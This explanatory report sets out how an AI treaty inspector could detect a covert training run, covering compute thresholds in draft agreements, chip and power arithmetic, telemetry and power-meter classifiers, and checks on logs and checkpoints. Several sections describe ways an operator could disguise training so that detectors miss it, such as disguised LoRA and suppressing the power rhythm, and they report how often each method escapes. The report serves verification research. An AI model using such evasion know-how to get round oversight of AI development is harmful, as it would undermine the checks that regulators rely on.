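# The technical skills an AI treaty inspector would need to detect a covert training run

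## What the inspector is looking for, and how large it is

An AI treaty inspector would check whether companies and states comply with an international limit on training large AI models. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have standing inspectorates, but no treaty limits AI training, so the job does not exist yet. There are a handful of draft agreements, some with numerical limits and detailed inspection rights. One of the fullest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. The paper sets out a complete treaty text with a commentary on each article.

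The breach that matters most here is a covert run, which is a training run above the agreed limit that the operator (the company or state that runs the chips) hides from inspectors. Whether an inspector can catch such a run depends a good deal on its size, which anyone can calculate from the limit, the speed of the chips and how long the operator is willing to wait.

### Training, inference and the machines that do both

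An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, together with a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. For a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At the start of training, the parameters are random, so the model's predictions of the next token are useless. The training program feeds in a batch of text, measures the error in the predictions, and calculates which way and how far to adjust each parameter to reduce that error. This set of corrections is called the gradient. The program applies the corrections and moves on to the next batch. A training run is the whole process, in which these steps are repeated many thousands of times.

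Inference means running a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The model produces output, but its parameters don't change.

Training and inference both run on AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's H100 is the usual unit of comparison. A server holds several chips, often eight, and a cluster is many servers joined by a fast network to work on one task. A large training run divides each batch among groups of chips. Each group computes a gradient from its share, and the groups then average their gradients so that every copy of the model receives the same correction. Because this averaging happens at every step, training needs much more network capacity than inference. Scher and colleagues note that, with the algorithms of 2025, slow cables between chips would in effect limit them to inference.

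An inspector can learn little from the type of chip, since an H100 can both train AI models and run them. In October 2026, more than two dozen academics proposed that factories switch to "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain the idea in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Until such chips replace the present stock, an inspector has to judge from what the chips do.

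The legal meaning of "training" is also wider than the textbook loop. Scher and colleagues count any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower task) and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and a program adjusts the parameters based on their scores. Producing those answers is inference, so a forbidden run may consist partly of an activity that the site is allowed to carry out.

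### The limits an inspector would enforce

The proposals measure a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and confusing that rate with the total is the most common mistake in reading these documents.

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, an operator would have to report the run before starting it, open its code and data to review, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would not have to be reported. A separate ban starts at 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The parameters of many are public, so a treaty could not recall those models and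 could only limit how much people improve them.

They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training, so they limit computation as a measurable proxy. Their limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times what they would permit.

A separate rule covers chips, which are measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Any set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility. Each state would have 120 days to register all such clusters, giving the location, type, number, serial numbers and network connections of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would be counted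 as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

The figure of 16 comes from calculating how long a small unregistered cluster would take to reach the reporting threshold and the ban. Sixteen H100s, using 8-bit numbers and running at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the reporting threshold, and two years to perform 10^24, the level at which training is banned.

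*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that only four set a numerical threshold. The MIRI draft sets it at 10^24 FLOP, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a ban at 10^25, and the other two propose bans at 10^27. Lawmakers have used similar figures for rules short of a ban. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the European Union's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk", and a Biden administration executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26.

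Proposed bans set limits on training compute that differ by a factor of a thousand, which changes what an inspector has to look for. At a limit of 10^27 operations, the inspector is looking for a facility that uses about as much electricity as a power station supplies. At 10^24, a prohibited training run could fit in a few dozen servers.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China lead the field, and any agreement would need both. Their talks have not yet covered limits on training. On 25 September 2026, during a state visit by President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the talks an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes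 both statements.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the alert mechanism was not yet operating in the days before the leaders' next meeting.

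That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the written statements contain no such agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI in general terms. On 20 November Trump told journalists that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when negotiations on them would start.

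None of this obliges anyone to limit a training run or admit an inspector. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement was missing, and suggested building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. An incident channel would be part of that first stage.

### Declared sites and hidden ones

If an agreement existed, an inspector would have to check two things. One is whether the chips at a declared site, meaning a data centre whose existence and chip count the operator has reported, were used only for the work the operator declared. The other is whether any unreported sites exist.

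The framework behind these two questions comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led from RAND, an American policy research organisation. It sorts checks by whether a use is declared rather than by where it takes place. For declared uses, inspectors verify that models and their outputs were produced as the operator claims and have the properties the rules require. To rule out undeclared uses, inspectors have to account for all the computing done in known data centres and establish that no actor has a hidden data centre or a large collection of chips spread over many small sites.

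To detect a covert run at a declared site, the inspector checks the operator's account of how its chips were used. If the operator reports that its chips spent 70% of a month on inference and were idle for the other 30%, the inspector needs to verify both figures, because either could hide a covert run. An undeclared site has no such account to check, so the search has to start with evidence from outside the building, such as chip purchases, electricity use and satellite images.

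Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

They think a full version of any one of these could verify compliance by itself, but full versions are some way off. They also think operators will probably be able to get round the on-chip and off-chip devices until researchers make substantial progress, and that the methods that rely on people need little preparation but may or may not reveal much.

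Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites. As limits fall, they expect inspectors to fail first at finding hidden sites, because a small facility looks like any other building, whereas an inspector can watch each chip at a known site however low the limit goes. Their confidence rests partly on the authorities being able to cut the power to the whole facility, as a last resort, if monitoring leaves doubts. That settles the technical question, which is the only one they set out to assess. But an inspector at a working commercial data centre would have to justify the shutdown with evidence, so the reliability of the meters and taps is still the main issue there.

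### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Two formulas give the scale. The first is a standard approximation for the computation that training a language model takes:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the gradient takes about four more. Inference needs only the first two. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those.

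Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.3 × 10^12), or almost exactly 10^25 FLOP. Training a model half that size on twice as much text takes the same amount. If an operator reports the number of parameters and tokens, an inspector can use this formula to check the declared FLOP figure in a minute.

For a run that nobody declared, N and D are unknown, and the inspector starts from the hardware instead:

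chips needed = C / (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a workload achieves. It never gets near 100% in a large run, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Scher and colleagues call 50% realistic but optimistic, and 40% is a reasonable planning figure.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would need 3,215 chips and draw 4.5 megawatts if the operator wanted to finish it in 90 days. This assumes that each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and runs at 40% utilisation. Each chip then performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 over the 7.78 million seconds in 90 days, and dividing 10^25 by that gives the number of chips. The power figure assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, the cooling and other overheads.

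The answer moves a long way when the assumptions do.

| Run of 10^25 FLOP | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Utilisation | Duration | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10^15 | 40% | 90 days | 3,215 |
| Operator in a hurry | 10^15 | 40% | 30 days | 9,645 |
| Patient operator | 10^15 | 40% | 365 days | 793 |
| Poorly tuned software | 10^15 | 20% | 90 days | 6,430 |
| Well tuned software | 10^15 | 50% | 90 days | 2,572 |
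| Older chip | 3 × 10^14 | 40% | 90 days | 10,717 |
| Same chip, 8-bit numbers | 2 × 10^15 | 40% | 90 days | 1,608 |

An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If a treaty counted two 8-bit operations as one, an operator could double its allowance by switching to 8-bit. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. Switching then no longer raises the limit, but the operator can still reach it with about half as many chips.

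Favourable assumptions also compound, reducing the number of chips needed. With 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation and a full year, the same 10^25 FLOP needs only 317 chips, about a tenth of the 3,215 in the base case. An inspector who treats 3,215 as a fixed figure will look for the wrong number of chips.

The number of chips and the power they need rise in direct proportion to the compute limit. On the base assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, and a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 320,000 chips and 450 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The base-case run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 4.5 megawatts, which is below that threshold.

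Better algorithms are another reason to expect the target to shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If negotiators lowered a limit at that pace to keep covering the same models, inspectors who had been looking for 3,215 chips would be looking for about 1,070 after a year and about 360 after two. Their draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as the use of chips, and the research restriction is probably its most contentious part.

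### The example site

This report applies each inspection method to the same hypothetical site, which has 512 servers of eight chips each, or 4,096 chips in total. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. The operator has declared the site, its chip count, and that it is used only for inference, which means running existing models to answer customers' questions. The rule in force forbids undeclared training runs above 10^25 FLOP. The site draws about 5.7 megawatts when every chip is working. It is moderate in size by present standards, but has about 250 times the capacity at which the MIRI draft would require registration.

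At 40% utilisation, the whole site can perform 1.27 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. A run at the limit would take 78% of that capacity, or 402 of the 512 servers working on nothing else for the full 90 days. The other 110 servers would have to handle all the inference that the operator claims to sell. If the operator stopped running inference, the site could finish the run in 71 days.

A run on that scale is hard to reconcile with the declaration. Either the customers received about a fifth of the service the site could have provided, or the operator has to invent customers. Both would give an inspector something to compare with outside records. The inspector's method also doesn't need to be precise, since it would be good enough to tell whether a site spent most of a quarter on training.

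An operator can remove much of this advantage by training more slowly. Spread over a year, the same run occupies 793 chips, or 19% of the site, and uses only about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP per quarter, which is 25% of the limit. An inspector who examined each quarter separately would find no breach, so the compute accounts have to carry over from one inspection to the next.

A lower limit has a similar effect. Under the 10^24 ban in the MIRI draft, the forbidden run would take 8% of the site for 90 days, or all of it for one week. The draft also sets a limit of 10^23 for further training of an existing model, and an inference site already holds such models. Reaching that limit would take four of the site's 512 servers about three months, or the whole site 17 hours.

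## Telling training from other work by power draw and chip readings

The operator of the example site has declared that its 4,096 chips only run existing models for customers. An inspector can test this without seeing any code or customer data, because a chip's power draw, temperature and memory use depend on the work it is doing, and training has phases that inference lacks. Three research teams built detectors on this principle in 2026. The detectors recognise ordinary training on one chip or one server very well but are less reliable when the operator disguises it. None of the teams tested their detectors on reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason and which consists mostly of inference.

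### One training step

A training step has three phases. The forward pass produces the model's predictions, the backward pass works back through the model to calculate the gradient, and the optimizer update uses the gradient to adjust the parameters.

The forward and backward passes consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the chip's arithmetic units busy and its power draw high. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as a forward pass alone on the same amount of text (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). An operator can spread that energy use over a longer period, but can't avoid it without training less.

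The optimizer update involves little arithmetic. The chip has to read and rewrite the parameters, so memory speed limits how fast the update runs, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a chip and found that the update usually appears as a brief, deep dip. They consider this dip the clearest mark of training.

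Training also needs more memory than running a finished model. The chip has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them, along with the gradient and the optimizer's running averages of earlier gradients. A common training set-up takes 16 bytes per parameter, before counting the intermediate results, whereas running the model takes two. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 gigabytes for training and 16 for running. But full memory by itself is weak evidence of training, because inference software fills the spare space with stored results for the conversations in progress.

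When many chips train one model, they alternate between computing and averaging their gradients, and their power draw falls during the averaging. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published figures in which this cycle repeats about once a second, computation takes up 55–80% of it, and power drops by about 30% during the averaging. Because all the chips go through the cycle together, the pattern should be visible in the whole building's electricity supply.

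Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip reads the customer's prompt in a forward pass over many tokens at once, which draws a lot of power. In the second, called decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time. The chip must read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token, so memory speed is the limit and the arithmetic units do less. Inference has no backward pass or optimizer update because there is no error to correct. At a busy service, requests also start and finish at different times, so the power draw has no steady rhythm.

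Prefill is the part of inference that most resembles training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and calculated how much arithmetic each one did per byte moved from memory. In 101 of them (35%), the figure fell within the range for training. An inspector therefore can't just treat everything above a certain level of power or arithmetic as training. The detectors track how the readings change over time.

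### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pretraining, which starts from random parameters, is the easiest kind of training to recognise. It repeats the three phases on a fixed collection of text for weeks or months. Fine-tuning repeats the same phases on a smaller collection. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which makes the optimizer update much shorter. In both classifier studies below, a disguised form of LoRA was the hardest workload to classify.

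Reinforcement learning is structured differently because the model must generate a fresh batch of answers for scoring before each update. *Jet-RL* (2026) divides the work into the same three workloads an inspector would be trying to separate. Generating answers is decoding, scoring them with other models is prefill, and only the update is training.

Generating answers takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collected measurements that put generation at about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step. Their own tests, with shorter answers, gave 49% and 58%. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that memory speed limits this generation just as it does when a model answers customers, so the two should load a chip in much the same way.

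In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project that adapted existing models to Cantonese, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers used 1,697 chip-hours. The other training stages used 327 in total, excluding the original pretraining of the existing models. For the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, a typical step in the main phase took 462 seconds, of which generation took 373.

Based on these figures, and assuming that generation runs as one continuous block, an inspector who recorded 30 seconds of the run at a random moment would have about a 74% chance of recording only generation. A perfect classifier would then correctly identify the chip's activity as inference. A recording of eight to ten minutes would normally include some of every phase, but an inspector who added up only the time spent training would still count less than a fifth of the run.

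Longer recordings don't solve the problem when different chips do different parts of the work. To avoid idle time, many developers now have one group of chips generate answers continuously while another group updates the model. The generating chips never perform a backward pass. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes more generally that rules that restrict training but not inference may do little to slow reinforcement learning.

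This training still differs from serving customers in some ways. Gholipour and colleagues note that the training software controls when each batch starts, that chips with short answers often sit idle until the longest answers are finished, and that the generating chips need new parameters after each update. An inspector might therefore see power rise sharply at the start of a batch, fall as answers finish, and rise again for the update, regardless of the time of day or the number of customers. The parameter transfers would also appear as network traffic. But nobody has tested a detector on these signs, and running the two groups of chips in parallel removes most of the idle time.

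*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. For reinforcement learning, this is already close to true at the level of a single chip. The inspector has to find out what happened to the answers after the chip generated them, which power readings can't show.

### The chip's own readings

Rahman and Tajdari sampled nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, once a second. These were the shares of time that the processor and the memory were busy, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out over the connection to the rest of the server. Collecting them does not measurably slow the chip, and they reveal nothing about the model's parameters or its training data.

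The researchers made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. They recorded training 867 times and inference 352 times. The other 185 recordings were of idle chips or other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. From each stretch of readings, they calculated 166 quantities, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether its pattern repeated at regular intervals.

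They gave these quantities to a random forest, a program that builds several hundred decision trees from labelled examples and combines their predictions. The version they recommend uses one forest to determine whether the work is machine learning and another to determine whether it is training. The second forest doesn't use absolute levels of power and memory, so an operator can't disguise training just by running the chip at the level typical of inference.

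The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows from recordings it had not seen before. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Accuracy was almost as high with five-second windows. To test it on unfamiliar hardware, the researchers used undisguised work and left out each of nine GPU models in turn, training the classifier on the other eight. It scored 100% on eight of the left-out models and over 99% on the B200.

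In 421 of the training recordings, nearly half, the researchers had tried to disguise the training. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and retrained the classifier to detect them. A classifier trained only on ordinary work did badly against the disguises, and in one case it detected none of the training. After retraining on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

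An inspector needs to know how well the classifier detects disguises it has not seen before. The researchers tested this by leaving out one family of disguises at a time. Average detection was 95.2% across the 18 families that did not rely on knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, and 92.2% across all 20. Detection fell below 90% for five families and was lowest, at 42.6%, for a form of LoRA designed by someone who had studied the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp later quoted the average for all 20 families as 98.2%, but that figure is the classifier's accuracy on the full set of recordings.

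Detection was much better when training was spread over several chips, at 99.6% or higher for every disguise. This is encouraging, since a run of 10^25 FLOP would need hundreds or thousands of chips. But the largest machine in the study had eight chips, so the researchers did not test training across servers. They also did not measure how much speed an operator loses by hiding from a classifier whose workings it knows, which they left to later work.

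### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current from outside by putting a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field around a wire, on the cables supplying a single H200. They took about ten million readings a second in recordings that each lasted five seconds.

The 930 recordings of ordinary work covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A two-stage random forest similar to Rahman and Tajdari's correctly classified 97% of the recordings as training, inference or other work when tested on language models that were not in its training data. Labeling every recording as training would have been right 55% of the time.

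The equipment could probably be simpler. Nearly all the useful information was in fluctuations slower than 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95% with only one reading in 256.

They made another 680 recordings of training under four disguises, and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% for the hardest, which was again a form of LoRA. The researchers then added a rule to detect the brief dip in current during the optimizer update, which lasted only about 1% of the recording. This raised detection to at least 98%. They had set the rule so that it caused no false alarms on their own ordinary recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had not used to set it.

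The four disguise methods also slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. If those figures held on the example site, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would need about 4,470 chips with the method that slows training least, compared with 3,215 without disguise. The site has only 4,096. Even if the operator used every chip and served no customers, the run would take about 98 days with that method and 230 with the slowest.

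The study's main weakness is that it recorded only the prefill stage of inference, so the chip never generated a token. This made the test harder in one way, because prefill resembles training, but it left out token generation, which takes up much of the time of a chatbot's chips.

### Comparing the two instruments

The inspector owns the probe, but the chip's own readings pass through software that the operator controls and could falsify. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on tamper-resistant hardware to guarantee the readings. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for substitutes in how long a chip takes to complete set tasks and access its memory, for cases where neither the chip nor its server can be trusted.

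Collecting the chips' own readings is far easier than installing probes. It requires no new sensors, and a computer can gather the readings from all 4,096 chips at once. Probes would have to go inside 512 servers and be protected against tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would probably also have to monitor the site continuously, which a commercial operator may well object to.

The evidence for the built-in readings is also broader, covering nine GPU models from four generations, while the evidence for the probe comes from one chip. Neither study included chips from Google, Huawei or AMD.

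An inspector would do best to use both chip readings and an external power meter. Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with readings from a plug-in meter for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used 68–80 watts. Under several of the disguises, it used 180–230 watts because the main processor was working hard to alter the chip's behaviour. This extra work was obvious from the plug-in meter but did not appear in the chip's readings. At the example site, one meter per rack could provide a similar check with far fewer sensors than one per chip.

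### False alarms among 4,096 chips

Even a false-positive rate of 3.06% produces many false flags at the example site, which has 4,096 chips. If the operator is honest and the inspector checks every chip for one 30-second window, the classifier will flag about 125 of them (4,096 × 0.0306). Over a day, which has 2,880 such windows, it will raise about 361,000 false flags.

A flag on one chip is therefore weak evidence. Suppose four servers, with 32 chips between them, are training, enough to reach the MIRI draft's 10^23 limit in about three months. The classifier would flag about 156 chips in a window, and only one in five of those would be training.

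The number of flags across the site is more informative. The table gives the expected number of flags in one window for several covert runs. One column uses the 98.9% detection rate and the other uses 42.6%, the worst result in the study. The lower rate is pessimistic for the larger runs because it came from LoRA on a single chip.

| Covert run at the example site | Chips training | Chips flagged at 98.9% detection | Chips flagged at 42.6% detection |
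|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 125 | 125 |
| 10^23 FLOP in about three months | 32 | 156 | 138 |
| 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | 320 | 432 | 252 |
| 10^25 FLOP in a year | 793 | 885 | 439 |
| 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 3,215 | 3,207 | 1,397 |

If the errors on different chips are independent, the number of false flags will usually be within two standard deviations, or about 22, of 125. Both 10^25 runs and the 10^24 run would then stand out in a single window, even at the worst detection rate. The 32-chip run would raise suspicion at the higher detection rate but would be indistinguishable from normal variation at the lower one.

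An inspector can judge individual chips by checking them over repeated windows. One simple rule is to raise an alarm only when a chip is flagged in at least three of five windows. If errors are independent, this cuts the expected number of false alarms from 125 to about one. The rule hardly affects the detection of ordinary training, but it lowers detection of the hardest disguise from 43% to 36%. A longer count works better for that disguise. Over 100 windows, or 50 minutes, an innocent chip would collect about three flags and a disguised one about 43, so a threshold of 15 would separate them almost perfectly.

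This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely at a real site. The 3.06% is an average over many kinds of work. It could mean that every non-training workload occasionally looks like training, or that most never do and a few always do. Repeating the test removes false alarms in the first case but not in the second, where the same chips will be flagged again in the next window. Chips at one site also tend to run the same software, so if the classifier misclassifies a workload on one chip, it may do so on hundreds.

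Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The classifier trained to resist disguises flagged every window of ordinary prefill as training. The one trained only on ordinary work flagged 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. The new recordings used a much smaller model and a different sampling rate, which may explain some of the failure, but an inspector would face differences like these at every site.

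Some operators keep separate servers for prefill. If the example site used 64 of its servers this way and the classifier made the same mistake, it would wrongly flag 512 chips in every window of the day. That is more than the table gives for an undisguised run of 10^24 FLOP. An inspector therefore needs to find out how many flags a site produces when it does only its declared work.

### Checking against the declared work

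Kimpson's own method starts from that idea. The inspector records the current a chip draws while it does each kind of work the operator has declared. A program learns what those recordings have in common, then flags anything that looks different. The program needs no examples of training runs, so the inspector doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise one.

He tested the method on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, with a model of 168 million parameters. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained disguised training, across five kinds of disguise. For continuous monitoring, he used overlapping five-second windows and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows were flagged. This caught all 188 periods of training he had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. He did not test the disguised LoRA that had caused the most trouble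 in the earlier studies.

Monitoring one chip produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 4,096 chips would produce about 465 false alarms an hour. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the chip was idle for most of that time. It served a model for less than half an hour, which is too little data to rule out six false alarms an hour on each chip that is generating answers.

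The method depends on the quality of the reference recordings. When Kimpson left prefill out of them, the program flagged all prefill, so an inspector would at least know that something was wrong. It is more dangerous if the operator runs training while the inspector is recording, since the program may then accept training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings. They would also have to record on several days, because with references from a single session, the program wrongly flagged 29% of the token generation recorded on other days. They would have to run some known training from time to time to check that the alarm still works. These test runs should be hard to distinguish from the declared work, since a faulty monitor can still catch the obvious cases.

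An alarm from this method shows only that the chip did something the operator had not declared. The program signalled an alarm almost continuously during ordinary computing tasks unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which may have an innocent explanation. At the example site, the operator would have to declare maintenance jobs, software tests and every new model before running them, or expect a visit from inspectors.

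### The rhythm of the whole site

A meter on the building's power supply avoids the problem of 4,096 separate verdicts. Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed a method for detecting a large training run's roughly once-a-second cycle in such a meter's readings. The software divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency in each piece. It then searches for a strong oscillation that continues from piece to piece, allowing its frequency to drift because real runs slow down when a chip overheats or a network link is congested.

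In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in a single five-minute window, with false alarms in 1% of windows. The detection rate of a simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 59% after a small drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so an ordinary billing meter, which records a total every 15 or 30 minutes, would be useless.

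Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective escaped detection in 73% of five-minute windows, but in their small-scale tests the operator needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model. On the example site, a run that would take 71 days using every chip would take about 137 days with this method.

A real run lasts for months, so the software combines the evidence from successive windows over a day. It compares each window with 5,000 simulated windows from an innocent site and updates a running total of the evidence for training. If only one innocent window in 100 would give as strong a result, the software multiplies the total by five. A typical innocent result multiplies it by about 0.7. The software raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. This method caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour and 87% within a day, with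 three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the rest, because the evidence for them did not grow over time.

The false-alarm rate again depends on how independent the windows are, and the authors expect false alarms to be harder to avoid at a real site than in their simulation. Some innocent equipment and software has a steady rhythm. A group of servers doing only prefill under constant load may repeat the same work about once a second, and so may a large batch of automated tests. On one A100, an earlier Nvidia chip, the card's power controller produced an oscillation at 0.31–0.45 cycles a second whenever the load varied. A site with such a rhythm could trigger an alarm every day even if it was doing exactly what it had declared.

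The inspector can deal with some of this by making a separate list of known rhythms for each site, as astronomers do with interference from their own instruments when they search for gravitational waves. A match with the list doesn't prove that the work is innocent, because an operator might adjust a training run to fit. Some data centres also have batteries or other equipment that smooths out their demand to protect the electricity grid. This could erase the rhythm, so the meter should go between that equipment and the chips.

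No one has yet tested the method on a real data centre. The simulated training power follows published measurements, but the simulated inference power comes from a model that had to be devised for the study and has not been compared with real readings. The most useful next step would be to test the method at a working inference site, which would show how often it mistakes innocent work for training.

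Even a correct alarm does not establish the size of the run. If the agreement allows small training runs, a site may legally show the power rhythm of training. Total energy use is a poor guide to a run's size because the energy per operation varies with the number format and the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated that in the worst case a power record could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. When they assumed that the inspector could repeat the declared work and impose further restrictions, the figure fell to about 6%. To find out whether a run exceeded 10^25 FLOP, an inspector therefore needs the operator's records and a way to check them.

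## Checking a site's logs, checkpoints and claimed computations

A large training run produces files that the operator needs to keep the run going and to restart it when a machine fails. An inspector can use these files to work out what the chips did and how much computing they performed. But the operator wrote the files and may have altered them. An inspector can test them by adding up the site's computing to see whether the declared work accounts for it, and by rerunning samples of that work on trusted machines.

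### What a training run leaves on disk

The operator declared the example site for inference only, so an inspector would look for records that inference would not normally produce.

| Record | What it contains | What would look wrong at an inference site |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Which job ran on which servers, and for how long | One job that holds hundreds of servers for weeks |
| Checkpoints | Copies of a model saved during training, so that the run can restart | A new file of several terabytes every few hours |
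| Loss curve | The model's prediction error at each step | A curve that falls over thousands of steps |
| Data manifest | The files of training text and the order in which the program read them | Tens of terabytes of text that no customer sent |
| Code history | Each version of the software and the settings for each job | Code for a backward pass or an optimizer |
| Storage log | What each server read from disk and wrote to it | Hundreds of servers writing at the same moment |
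| Failure record | Crashed jobs, faulty chips and restarts | Hundreds of servers that stop together and resume from one file |

Checkpoints are especially useful because their size shows whether they were saved to resume training. To resume a run, the operator has to save the optimizer's running averages as well as the parameters. Training usually keeps 16 bytes per parameter in memory, and a checkpoint needs 12 to 14 of them, since each step calculates a new gradient and the old one doesn't have to be saved. For a model with 200 billion parameters, the checkpoint is 2.4 to 2.8 terabytes, while the finished model takes only 0.4 terabytes in 16-bit numbers. An inference site has no reason to keep writing files of the larger size, though it has good reasons to copy the finished model.

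A job's length also has to fit its description. Suppose the scheduler log lists a nine-day job on 64 servers, and the operator says it was a test of the same 200-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of exam questions. At two operations per parameter for each token, the test would need 4 × 10^20 FLOP. The 64 servers would finish that in 33 minutes at 40% utilisation, or in a little over two hours at 10%. In nine days at 40%, they could perform 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than the MIRI draft allows for further training of an existing model.

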